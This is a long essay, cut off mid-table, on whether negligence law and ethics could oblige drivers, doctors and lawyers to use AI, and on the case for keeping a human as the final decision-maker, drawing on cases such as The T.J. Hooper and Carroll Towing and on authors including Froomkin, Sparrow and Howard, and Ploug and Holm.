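In *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* (North Dakota University System), the philosopher Dennis Cooley sets five conditions for a duty to use a technology such as driverless cars. The technology must significantly reduce the risks that a person imposes on others without their agreement, and the possible harm must be severe. There must be no alternative that achieves the same benefits considerably more efficiently, and none that shares the risks much more fairly. The technology must also not burden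 the user excessively, so a person who can't afford a driverless car, or lives where none operates, has no duty to use one.

### The person who keeps driving

Sparrow and Howard argue that drivers may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. Society still lets people drive because getting around has required some danger to others. It does not tolerate danger that travel doesn't require, which is why the public supports laws against drunk driving. Once a driverless car can make the same journey with less risk to third parties, the extra danger from a human driver becomes unnecessary too. Sparrow and Howard compare the human driver at that point to a drunk robot, and conclude that manual driving should then be illegal.

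The argument depends on whether self-driving cars reduce the risk to third parties, not on their overall safety. A car that protected its passengers better but hit just as many pedestrians might be worth selling, yet it would give pedestrians no new complaint against human drivers.

The comparison with drunk driving also depends on a large gap in safety. If a driverless car poses 10% less risk to others, a human driver poses about 11% more risk than the car. The law routinely accepts differences of that kind, and Sparrow and Howard admit that it permits more danger than a lower speed limit would. If the car poses 90% less risk, the human is ten times as dangerous, and the comparison is much more convincing. Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that the public has never demanded compulsory speed limiters. They reply that people will resent human drivers more because a driverless car frees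 its owner from a chore, while a speed limiter only restricts the driver. This is a prediction about public opinion, and it does not explain why one unnecessary risk is wrong and the other is not.

Differences between drivers also complicate the argument. Sparrow and Howard note that a small minority of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose that nine in ten drivers have 1 serious crash per 10 million miles, the rest have 11, and all drive equally far. The average is 2. A driverless car with 1.5 crashes would have 25% fewer than the average but 50% more than most drivers. The average would fall to 1.5 if everyone switched to it, but to 1.05 if only the reckless drivers did.

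Cooley favours something like the second policy. He would require full automation for a small group, such as people who repeatedly drive drunk, and leave average drivers free to choose. He would not generally require it for teenagers, despite their high crash rate, because they need practice to become competent. Sparrow and Howard respond to the general problem by arguing that a machine able to outperform the average driver will soon outperform the best one. If it does, the careful driver can no longer object that she is safer driving herself. Until then, a ban on human driving would put her at greater risk than if she drove herself, because of other people's recklessness.

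Cooley also defends a liberty to drive. He thinks that making decisions for oneself is part of being human, and that machines that take over too many decisions could make people childlike. This is a reason for caution, but it seems to apply only weakly to driving. People who ride trains still make plenty of decisions, and a driver who exercises her own judgment puts other people at risk. The freedom to travel is also different from the freedom to drive, and driverless cars would let many people travel who are blind or too frail to drive. A reader raised a more serious worry on Schneier's blog, that governments could easily control driverless cars centrally. A person who is not allowed to drive could be stranded if the authorities or the fleet's owner refused to carry her. A lower crash rate would not address that worry, though a legal right to be carried might.

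Early enthusiasts expected a quick ban on human driving. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* describes a proposal by the journalist Kevin Roose to start with small fines for human drivers in 2018 and make driving a crime by 2020. Sparrow and Howard were more cautious about the politics, because people keep their cars for about a decade and many love driving. They thought governments would more plausibly require new cars to have no manual controls, or forbid people to steer a car that can drive itself.

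Sparrow and Howard also expected lawsuits to come before legislation. A pedestrian hurt by someone who had switched off a safer driving system could sue that person for negligently taking the wheel. A victim could also sue the manufacturer, arguing that a car with a steering wheel had become a defective design. They think the suit against the driver would probably succeed if the system was much less likely to crash, either in general or in that situation. Even so, the pedestrian could lose on causation, because the safer system might have hit her too.

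## How negligence law could require doctors and lawyers to use AI

Sparrow and Howard expected lawsuits against human drivers to come before any ban on human driving, and doctors and lawyers could face similar lawsuits. Under negligence law, judges and juries decide case by case which tools a careful professional must use, so a court could decide without a new statute that a radiologist should have used AI. An American court reached a similar decision about radios almost a century ago.

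### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a forecast of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Coastal tugs did not customarily carry one, and courts had sometimes accepted the lack of a custom as a complete defence.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugs at fault for lacking suitable radios. As Froomkin and colleagues recount, he observed that such radios were inexpensive and that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts had to make the final decision about what care required. Some tugs did carry radios, and Hand concluded that their owners "were right, and the others too slack".

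By this reasoning, a patient whose tumour went unnoticed could argue negligence without showing that most hospitals use AI. She could point to the hospitals that do, the system's price, and the warning it would have given. She would still have to prove causation, as the cargo and barge owners did. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, but a radiologist might testify that she would have dismissed the AI's mark, so leaving the system off made no difference. The court would then have to consider whether dismissing the mark would itself have been careless.

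### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Hand generalized this reasoning in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability.

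In an invented example, an AI system that checks chest scans costs a hospital $5 a scan. In one scan out of 100, it raises a false alarm that the radiologist would not have raised. Each of these false alarms costs $1,500 in extra tests and worry, or an average of $15 a scan. A late diagnosis does $400,000 worth of harm. The table compares two versions of the system that differ in how often they catch a treatable tumour the radiologist would have missed.

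| | One extra tumour per 4,000 scans | One extra tumour per 40,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Software, per scan | $5 | $5 |
| Extra false alarms, per scan | $15 | $15 |
| Total burden (*B*) | $20 | $20 |
| Harm avoided (*P* × *L*) | $100 | $10 |
| Negligent to go without it? | Yes | No |

Even if the second version were free, its false alarms would cost more than the harm it prevents, so a low price does not settle whether negligence law requires its use. A radiologist could have a duty to use an AI that is less accurate overall than she is, if it catches enough of the tumours she misses, but she would hardly have a duty to defer to it.

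Courts rarely have figures this precise, and a judge may tell the jury only that the defendant had to take reasonable care. But Richard Posner, then a law professor, called *Carroll Towing* one of the few attempts to explain what reasonable care means.

### Why doctors could rely on custom

If courts applied these two cases to medicine, a duty to use good, cheap AI would follow quite easily, but for most of the twentieth century they did not. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that American doctors began the century under the same rule as everyone else and, as their social status rose, gained the privilege of setting their own legal standard.

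Judges and scholars defended the privilege mainly because they thought jurors without medical training should not be able to condemn a treatment that most doctors use, and because they trusted doctors, unlike railways or merchants, to put safety ahead of profit. In 2017 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a decision stating that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

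Under a strict version of this rule, the AI's accuracy is irrelevant as long as most radiologists don't use it. A radiologist who adopts it early risks liability if it misleads her, because she has departed from custom. Peters, who advised the drafters of the American Law Institute's new restatement, complains that the rule protects obsolete practice too much and innovation too little.

He also doubts that doctors have earned the trust it is based on. Cancer surgeons were once so sure of the radical mastectomy that they blocked trials of it for decades, and it turned out to be worthless. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients got the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order its services far more often than doctors who don't. This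 last finding is relevant to AI because radiologists who decide whether competent practice includes an AI reader are judging a possible competitor.

The rule is also hard to apply. Expert witnesses often do not know what share of doctors would have done what the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer suggested that finding out would take a national survey. In many states that officially follow custom, judges let the experts say whether the care was acceptable.

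Peters reports that by 2000, 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected the custom rule and nine more had adopted the standard of a reasonable physician, together about 40% of the states. He considers a precise count virtually impossible because many states use conflicting language.

### An eye test that few doctors gave

The Supreme Court of Washington had overridden medical custom much earlier, in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A woman under 40 lost much of her sight to glaucoma, a disease that raises the pressure inside the eye. Her ophthalmologists had not measured that pressure in time, and their profession did not routinely test people her age because glaucoma is rare at that age. The court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held that omitting such a cheap and important test was negligent, whatever the profession's standards.

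The decision was unpopular, and Froomkin and colleagues report that no other court followed it directly. The cost of testing explains why doctors objected. The judges had evidence that glaucoma affects about one in 25,000 people under 40. If a test costs $10, one round of testing costs $250,000 for each case found, before anyone pays for the follow-up of false alarms. Preventing blindness may well be worth that much, but a court sees only the patient whom a test would have saved, not the 24,999 others who would have paid for a normal result. The same problem would arise with AI that searches routine scans for very rare diseases.

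### What the 2024 restatement changes

The American Law Institute approved its restatement of medical malpractice law on May 21, 2024 (Practical Neurology, *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report*, 2025). The new standard of care, in Section 5, requires doctors to provide the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances (quoted in Epocrates, *Malpractice*, 2025).

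The new rule requires the care that doctors regard as competent, whereas the old one required only the care they ordinarily give. These can differ because doctors may know that they and their colleagues are giving less care than they should. Peters quotes a draft comment on Section 5, according to which it "should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care" in such a case.

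Suppose 80% of radiologists read scans without AI. If experts testify that most radiologists now consider AI part of competent practice, and that they work without it only because their hospitals won't pay for it, a jury could find that the 80% all fall short of competent care. But if those radiologists sincerely and widely regard an unaided reading as competent, the new standard seems to protect them, even where Hand's formula would favour using AI. The ophthalmologists in *Helling* might well have won under this standard, because their profession saw no need for the test. So the restatement weakens custom as a defence but doesn't give juries the full power that Hand claimed for courts in *The T.J. Hooper*.

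The restatement also gives more weight to written guidelines. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, an article in the medical journal JAMA, notes that the restatement endorses evidence-based guidelines but leaves open how courts should treat guidelines of uneven quality. A guideline that recommends AI could therefore matter in court before most doctors have followed it. Brian Anderson, who heads the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI, says in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that once professional groups write AI into their standards, patients harmed by a failure to use it will be able to sue.

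Unlike legislation, a restatement binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it, and states may do so at different times or only in part. Mark Hall, one of the legal scholars who drafted it, describes the common law as both adaptable and slow. In *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, he gives the example of malpractice law, which is still mostly based on the idea of one doctor treating one patient, although teams and institutions now provide much of the care. This matters for AI because hospitals usually decide whether to buy an AI system, yet the drafters made no bold move towards holding hospitals liable for everything that goes wrong inside them.

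### How superior AI would become the standard of care

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict that malpractice law will come to require AI diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than doctors' own. They define a superior system as one whose accuracy is higher by a statistically significant margin. For simplicity, they assume that it reduces either missed diagnoses or false alarms without increasing the other. The mammography AI that Sossavi and colleagues tested would not qualify, because it raised more false alarms than the average radiologist. They also assume that the AI replaces a consulting specialist, such as a radiologist, while another doctor still treats the patient.

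In states that apply ordinary negligence rules to doctors, a court would find it unreasonable not to use an AI that outperforms them, unless the AI was very expensive. States that still judge doctors by customary practice would require it later, after most specialists had adopted it. Froomkin and colleagues expect the threat of liability to lead hospitals and insurers to require the AI, at least as an assistant. Medical ethics and the wish to save money would also encourage its use.

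They find precedents in older technology. In 1910 a court in Washington state considered testimony that doctors used X-rays only as a matter of extreme care, and declined to treat the failure to take one as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a malpractice claim. The automated defibrillator, which restarts a stopped heart, became standard equipment for first responders when a working group endorsed it in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on its clinical use.

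New medical technology usually meets resistance because it may carry its own risks, need special training, or cost too much for a small clinic. Froomkin and colleagues argue that diagnostic AI avoids most of these obstacles because it is a remote service. A clinic takes the scan with equipment it already has and sends it to a computer elsewhere. Courts once excused rural doctors from matching the resources of a city hospital, but a clinic that can send a scan over the internet has much less of an excuse.

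Most of the cost of AI comes from building and training it, so analysing one more scan should cost little. Froomkin and colleagues compare it to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An advanced MRI scanner can cost $3 million, yet failing to use one is often malpractice because so many patients share the expense. If the scanner serves 30,000 patients, its purchase price comes to $100 each. AI should cost even less per patient, although Froomkin and colleagues call their view of its pricing informed speculation.

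Besides the price of a scan, the burden includes testing the system on local patients and training the hospital's staff. But a doctor whose hospital has already done both can't cite those costs as a reason for leaving the system off.

Froomkin and colleagues expect a doctor and an AI together to become the standard of care if the combination is demonstrably better than the AI alone and doesn't cost too much. Once the AI performs as well by itself, using it alone would satisfy the law.

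One of Froomkin and colleagues' own examples shows how a court that adopts a technology too soon can make it risky for doctors to stop using it. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths in labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those findings, but malpractice verdicts continued, and hospitals still use the monitors in most American births. Froomkin and colleagues' prediction therefore depends heavily on AI being "demonstrably" better.

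### Why overruling the AI becomes risky

So far the argument supports a duty to use AI. It moves towards a duty to defer when the doctor has the AI's output and disagrees with it. Froomkin and colleagues write that a doctor who overrides a machine that is significantly more likely to be right on its own would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". The doctor could offer the jury only her reasons for disagreeing, while the patient's lawyer could show them a correct warning, studies of the system's accuracy, and the harm that followed when she overrode it.

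Patients also have a reason to sue over a doctor's failed overrides but not her successful ones. In the earlier invented example, a careful doctor overruled a rule in 40 cases because of a decisive fact and was right in 30 of them. She made the diagnoses more accurate overall, but the other 10 patients might sue her. If she had never overruled the rule, its mistakes might have harmed the 30 patients she got right, but she could have told each of them that she had followed the standard of care. Fear of liability would push her to defer even though deferring would make her results worse.

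The law gives some protection to a doctor who overrules the AI, because the patient must still prove that her decision was unreasonable. Froomkin and colleagues also say that a doctor who believes the AI is wrong has a duty to step in, and that relying on a ludicrous diagnosis could be gross negligence. A doctor with a doubtful output could therefore be sued whether she follows it or overrules it. Froomkin and colleagues would change the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

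Under *Carroll Towing*, the reasonable course can lie between obeying the AI and ignoring it. Suppose the AI marks a spot that the radiologist considers harmless, and that one in 200 such spots is a tumour. If a late diagnosis does $400,000 of harm, the expected harm from dismissing the spot is $2,000. A biopsy costs $3,000, counting its pain and risk, so it is not worth doing. A second look by a colleague costs $50 and, if it would catch half of the tumours, avoids $1,000 of expected harm. Even if the colleague also sent one harmless spot in ten for biopsy, the total cost would be only about $350. On these figures, the radiologist would be negligent if she dismissed the mark without asking anyone, but she would have no duty to accept it.

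### The safest use of AI under current law

Price, Gerke and Cohen, in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), reach a more conservative result by asking how present law would treat a doctor who receives an AI recommendation. The recommendation may match the standard treatment or depart from it, it may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it. In four of the eight combinations the patient gets the wrong treatment and suffers harm:

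| AI recommends | Doctor | Patient receives | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, wrongly | Follows | Standard treatment | No |
| Standard treatment, rightly | Rejects | Unusual treatment | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, rightly | Rejects | Standard treatment | No |
| Unusual treatment, wrongly | Follows | Unusual treatment | Yes |

The last two columns show that liability depends on the treatment, not on whether the doctor follows the AI's advice. A doctor who gives standard care is probably safe even if she rejects good advice, while one who departs from standard care takes a risk even if the AI recommended it. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This wastes much of the value of a better system, which helps most when it correctly disagrees with ordinary practice.

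Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude that doctors who act on an AI's mistake should expect to bear the consequences, based on older cases in which health professionals relied on other people's mistakes. Courts have let claims proceed against professionals who relied on a faulty intake form or gave patients literature containing errors, and have been reluctant to let doctors shift blame to a drug company that gave inadequate warnings. A patient could also sue a hospital for adopting a system it lacked the expertise to check, or for failing to adopt one that would have improved care.

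In late 2025, Gerke still believed the safest way to use AI was as "a confirmatory tool" (Medical Economics, *Inside AI malpractice law*, 2025), though she thought jurors' views might already be shifting.

These findings mostly concern a different stage from the one Froomkin and colleagues describe. The doctor in the third row of the table is protected only while going against the AI still counts as standard care. If following a proven system became the standard, the answer in that row could change to yes.

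The two groups disagree about how soon that could happen. Many American courts protect a doctor who follows a "respectable minority" of the profession, even if most doctors do something else. Price, Gerke and Cohen have since argued that this rule will protect doctors who work without AI for the foreseeable future. Froomkin and colleagues read the rule as covering genuine disagreement about which treatment is best, not a minority's refusal to modernize when a new technology is demonstrably better. Both could be right about different systems. The rule would more easily protect a radiologist who declines an AI with mixed results than one who declines an AI that has proved better in every large trial.

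### Judging people against a "reasonable computer"

The law professor Ryan Abbott would go further than either group. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he proposes that once computers are safer than people at a task, courts should compare a human defendant with a computer instead of a reasonable person. To encourage automation, he would also make the suppliers of such systems liable only for negligence, instead of strictly liable for defects.

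For Froomkin and colleagues, a radiologist breaches her duty by failing to use a system she should have used. Under Abbott's proposal, her mistake could itself be the breach if a computer would have avoided it, however careful she was by human standards. She could still read scans unaided, but she would have to pay for errors the computer would not have made. That would suit a society that wants to respect a doctor's choice and still compensate the patients it harms.

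Applying negligence law here is difficult because people and computers make different mistakes. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the doctor makes 100 errors and the computer makes 80, with 50 in common. The doctor would be liable for the 50 errors that only she made, although using the computer alone would have reduced the total by only 20. She would get no credit for the 30 patients she diagnosed correctly and the computer misdiagnosed. Courts could avoid this by comparing overall records, but a negligence case is about what happened to one patient.

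### Lawyers who work without AI

Lawyers are also usually judged by their own profession's standards, but they have written rules of conduct as well. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules that states adapt and enforce through discipline. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, and in 2012 the ABA added to its commentary on the rule that this includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, known as the duty of technological competence. Breaking a rule of conduct does not automatically entitle a client to damages, though a court may treat it as evidence of negligence.

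The ABA's ethics committee applied the duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. According to Foley's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*, lawyers must reasonably understand the technology, or get help from someone who does, and must keep that understanding current. The committee also speculated that lawyers might one day have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. For now, a lawyer who understands the tools and has good reason to work without them can comply with the opinion.

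Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan, made a similar prediction at a panel discussion in January 2026. Vilensky (2026), in *NY Federal Judge Questions if Avoiding AI Could Be Malpractice*, quotes him as saying "there may come a point" when lawyers commit malpractice by not using AI. Furman also imagined a fee dispute in which someone refuses to pay for thousands of hours spent on tasks that AI could have done in 30 seconds.

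Disputes over legal bills may reach the courts before negligence claims do. A client who sues for malpractice over a lost case generally has to prove that she would otherwise have won it, whereas someone who challenges a bill only has to show that the hours were unnecessary. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), a Canadian judge was deciding how much of the winning side's legal costs the loser should pay. He objected to a charge for legal research and remarked that AI would have significantly reduced the lawyers' preparation time. He did not find anyone negligent, but his remark suggests how AI could still change what counts as a reasonable amount of work.

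The strongest case for a duty to use AI in legal work is probably document search. A lawyer searching a million documents by hand for a few relevant letters could miss them, and a client might reasonably complain if nobody had mentioned a faster and more accurate method. But a duty to search with AI would not require the lawyer to accept its conclusions. Barry Scheck, a defence lawyer on the same panel as Furman, pointed out that lawyers already face disciplinary committees over filings full of AI errors.

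Lawyers also have less reason than radiologists to defer to AI, because they can check much of what it gives them. A lawyer can look up a case the AI cites and see whether it exists and supports the argument, whereas a radiologist who looks again at a marked shadow may still not know whether it is cancer. The difference is smaller when a lawyer uses AI to predict the outcome of a trial, since nobody can check that prediction before the verdict. But the client decides whether to accept a settlement, so the lawyer's duty would be to report the prediction and say how much she trusts it.

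### No ruling so far

As of October 2026, no court appears to have published a decision finding a doctor or lawyer negligent for failing to use AI. Furman was making a prediction, and the judge in *Cass* was ruling on costs. In England, a taskforce on technology law has concluded that professionals can be negligent for not using AI. But the senior judge who chairs it acknowledges in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* that few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts. Berz would recognise a duty to use AI only where an institution has endorsed the system and doctors can understand it well enough to judge its advice.

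The lack of a ruling is weak evidence against Froomkin and colleagues' prediction, because the prediction applies only once an AI system is demonstrably superior. Most malpractice disputes also settle before a court decides them, so a hospital could pay a patient over its failure to use AI without creating a precedent.

A patient who does get to trial may struggle to prove what the unused system would have found. If the hospital has kept her scan and the developer has kept the version of the software on sale at the time, an expert can run the scan through that version. Froomkin and colleagues point out that if the system has changed continually as it took in new data, she would need a perfect copy of the data it could have relied on at the time.

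## The case for keeping the final decision with a human

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict that malpractice law will push hospitals towards machine diagnosis, but they want to change the law so that doctors keep a real part in every diagnosis, even after AI has become better at diagnosing.

People who defend leaving the final decision to a human by pointing to AI's mistakes will lose the argument when a better system arrives. Their case will last longer if they grant that the machine is right more often than the person who is allowed to overrule it, and look for other reasons to give her that power.

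### Someone who has to answer

A patient who has an unnecessary operation because of a misdiagnosis can ask the doctor to account for it. The doctor may also have to answer to a hospital, a disciplinary board or a court. An AI system can't lose a licence or pay damages. Froomkin and colleagues note that it has no legal identity, so the law attributes its decisions to the people or companies that act on them. If the law will blame the doctor, it seems only fair to let the doctor decide. American aviation rules also pair responsibility with control. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is "the final authority" on its operation, even when the autopilot does most of the flying.

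Answering for a decision also means giving reasons for it. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2023) describe how a doctor compares the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and picks the best fit. If the patient asks why, she can go through the steps. Many AI systems combine so many factors that nobody can retrace their reasoning. Ploug and Holm add that explaining a diagnosis is a moral act, because the doctor has to judge what the patient can understand, what matters to him and where he is vulnerable. They expected AI to outperform doctors in some fields long before it could explain a diagnosis in this way. They wrote just before ChatGPT appeared, and software that can discuss a diagnosis in plain language weakens their prediction, although a fluent explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer.

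The other side can reply that somebody can answer for a decision without having made it. A hospital that tells its radiologists to follow an AI can take responsibility for choosing it and compensate any patients the AI harms. They can also reply that a good explanation doesn't make up for a worse diagnosis. Ploug and Holm themselves think it could be wrong to withhold a significantly better AI diagnosis merely because no doctor could reconstruct it. They would tell the patient what data the system uses, how it may be biased, how well it performs and which parts of the work it does. But Gerdes (2025) warns that preferring accuracy to explanation could lead to "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows a recommendation she doesn't understand and the patient follows the doctor.

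A human signature may also provide only the appearance of accountability. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises requirements for human oversight, which governments around the world have adopted, and Solove and Matsumi (2024) note that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to save money by giving each remaining doctor more AI diagnoses to check. Eventually she may have time to catch only absurd errors, such as Watson's suggestion on *Jeopardy!* that Toronto is an American city, but she would still be liable for everything she approved. Froomkin and colleagues compare her to a "crumple zone", the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

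Accountability is a good reason to give a doctor the final say only if she can use that authority. According to *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, clinicians need enough information and opportunity to understand an AI-mediated decision, and the power to reverse it. If a radiologist gets only one minute per scan, the hospital that set her workload should answer for the mistakes.

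### What the person affected may insist on

In 2020 Ploug and Holm proposed that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. If a patient refused, her doctors could still use equipment that contains AI, but they would have to make the diagnosis and plan the treatment themselves. In a 2023 article they defend this as a political right. A patient is also a citizen, and she may worry about what society will become if machines make such decisions. Refusing lets her act on that worry, as long as it is rational and she could defend it to other citizens on grounds they might share. This defence doesn't assume that AI is inaccurate, so it would still apply if AI improved.

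The condition is awkward because somebody would have to decide whose worries qualify. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients in Britain's health service can ordinarily refuse treatment for any reason. But it adds that professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run, so it is unclear whether a patient could stop an AI from analysing a slide of her tissue. One patient interviewed for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, thought doctors should choose their own tools, since nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer. Many other participants wanted patients to have a say. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey of people having scans, most wanted to be able to opt out of AI, though many favoured using it if it could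 find disease that might otherwise be missed.

A right to refuse AI is worth little unless patients have a reasonable alternative. If hospitals stop replacing radiologists who retire, keeping a few for patients who refuse AI could be expensive and make other patients wait longer.

Ploug and Holm see other weaknesses in the right to refuse AI. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but does nothing to correct them, and she gives up its benefits. As those benefits grow, fewer patients may be willing to refuse. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which another AI could provide. That AI would have to be an independent system, because a fixed model that misreads a scan will misread it every time. Holm (2024) still lists a right to "human only" care alongside the right to a second opinion.

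Ploug and Holm also argue that health services should have to offer patients a decision by AI alone if it is likely to produce a better outcome than one involving a human. This leaves the final decision with a human, the patient, who might choose the AI. The patient's right to decide is therefore a poor argument for the doctor's authority.

A criminal defendant has no such choice, so his claim to a human judge needs a different basis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) propose a principle of role-reversibility, which holds that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror, for example, knows that she could one day be on trial. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

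In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a means to further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they will never bear, it might be enough that the legislators who control the AI have to live under the same laws.

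Some critics would give people affected by a decision a right to a better machine rather than to a human. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument that a right to a human decision could block improvements, though Huq concedes that machines may be worse than people at some decisions. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, appeals to humans can add errors if the complaints come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their grades. Suppose an algorithm misgrades 50 of 1,000 students and 100 students appeal. If the reviewers correct 8 wrong grades but mistakenly raise 20 right ones, errors rise from 50 to 62.

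That is a good objection to letting everyone appeal to a human, but it doesn't rule out human review in selected cases. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing data-driven rules by how well they account for the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. A rule with an excellent average record could fail that test for someone who faces prison because of an uncertain prediction.

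### Decisions that accuracy cannot settle

As with the biopsy discussed earlier, the right treatment can depend on what the patient values, even if the predictions are perfect. In an invented example, a man with throat cancer has an 80% chance of surviving for five years if surgeons remove his voice box and a 65% chance with radiotherapy, which would preserve his voice. If he values survival with his voice at 1, death at 0 and survival without his voice at *v*, surgery is worth 0.8*v* to him and radiotherapy 0.65. He should choose surgery only if *v* is above about 0.81. A singer might put *v* at 0.6 and choose radiotherapy, while someone who mainly wants to see his grandchildren grow up might put it at 0.95 and choose surgery.

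Solove and Matsumi add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be expressed in numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. If the records contain survival rates but nothing about what losing a voice is like, a system might recommend surgery to everyone. Froomkin and colleagues argue that humans can also change their goals, while an AI keeps optimizing for the measure of success its designers chose. For example, a doctor who notices a new side effect can start to weigh it against the relief a treatment brings.

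A defender of AI can reply that the system should ask the patient for *v* and then do the arithmetic. Researchers have also suggested using AI to predict what patients who can't speak for themselves would want. The German doctors surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* were hesitant, partly because they feared a loss of individuality and doubted that the system could explain its answers. But relatives and doctors also have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, and a survey of doctors' attitudes can't show whether they or the AI would guess more accurately.

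*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) defends keeping some human judgment in criminal justice even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". It argues that a humane legal system needs mercy, which role-reversibility makes easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. This may persuade someone who thinks mercy has to come from a person who could have been harsh and chose not to be, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about sentence length, since a program could shorten sentences for sick or remorseful defendants.

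The argument from values is strong for sentencing and for choosing a treatment, but weak for reading scans, because whether a shadow is a tumour is a question of fact. Someone still has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms to decide how suspicious a shadow must be before the system marks it. But a screening programme can set that threshold openly for all its patients. If each radiologist applied her own, women with the same scans and wishes would get different care.

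### Diagnostic monoculture

In their main argument, Froomkin and colleagues accept accuracy as the goal but question whether machines will stay more accurate than doctors. They fear a diagnostic monoculture, in which machine diagnosis becomes the medical and legal standard in a specialty and human doctors contribute less and less.

Developers train and test diagnostic AI on the medical records of past cases, and for scans the "right answers" are usually the opinions of a panel of doctors. This becomes a problem once AI makes nearly all the diagnoses, because new records then mostly repeat its own conclusions.

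When machines take over specialists' work, demand for those specialists falls, students choose other fields and medical schools spend their money elsewhere. Froomkin and colleagues cite a study of robotic surgery in which only a minority of trainees became competent, because the robot left them little to do. The evidence on radiology was mixed when they wrote in 2019. Fear of AI was discouraging many Canadian medical students from entering the field, but the share of American applicants choosing diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010.

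A shortage of specialists would matter most when equipment changes. A radiologist can usually recognise a tumour on a sharper image from a new scanner, but an AI trained on the old images may need thousands of new ones labelled with the correct diagnosis, and few experts may be left to label them. The old AI can sometimes label the new images if enough patients have both kinds of scan. That is easy with photographs of skin, but a second CT scan would expose many patients to extra radiation. This part of the problem will shrink if developers learn to train AI on far fewer examples, as Froomkin and colleagues accept they might.

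Errors also become harder to detect. If an AI always recommends the same drug for a type of cancer, the records will never show whether radiotherapy would have worked better. If it misses a slow-growing tumour, nobody may find out for years, or at all if the patient dies of something else first.

Froomkin and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their article. They claim that the AI might stop improving, and that nobody could be confident it was still as good as when doctors began to rely on it. They don't claim that it must get worse.

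An AI's mistakes are harder to detect in treatment than in diagnosis. A tumour that the AI misses can keep growing, and doctors may find it when the patient develops symptoms. Patients' later illnesses, such as the interval cancers in the Norwegian mammography study, therefore provide some evidence that doesn't come from the AI, although it arrives late. But doctors can't observe the benefits of a treatment that nobody tried. Human doctors face this problem without AI too, as Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge, because they can't ethically leave patients with deadly diseases untreated for comparison.

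### A standard of care that requires a doctor

Froomkin and colleagues would define the standard of care as an AI system plus meaningful review by a doctor, so AI alone would not satisfy the law, however accurate it became. A patient could still sue over a bad override, but showing that the doctor had departed from the AI's diagnosis would not be enough. The doctor would defend the override on the facts of the case, as she would any other decision. Froomkin and colleagues admit that "meaningful" is vague and would let courts decide what it requires. European data protection law has a similar gap. It lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* reports that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

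They consider many alternatives, including these:

| Alternative | Froomkin and colleagues' objection |
|---|---|
| Leave the problem to the market | Developers would have to train and employ doctors whose labels they might not need for years |
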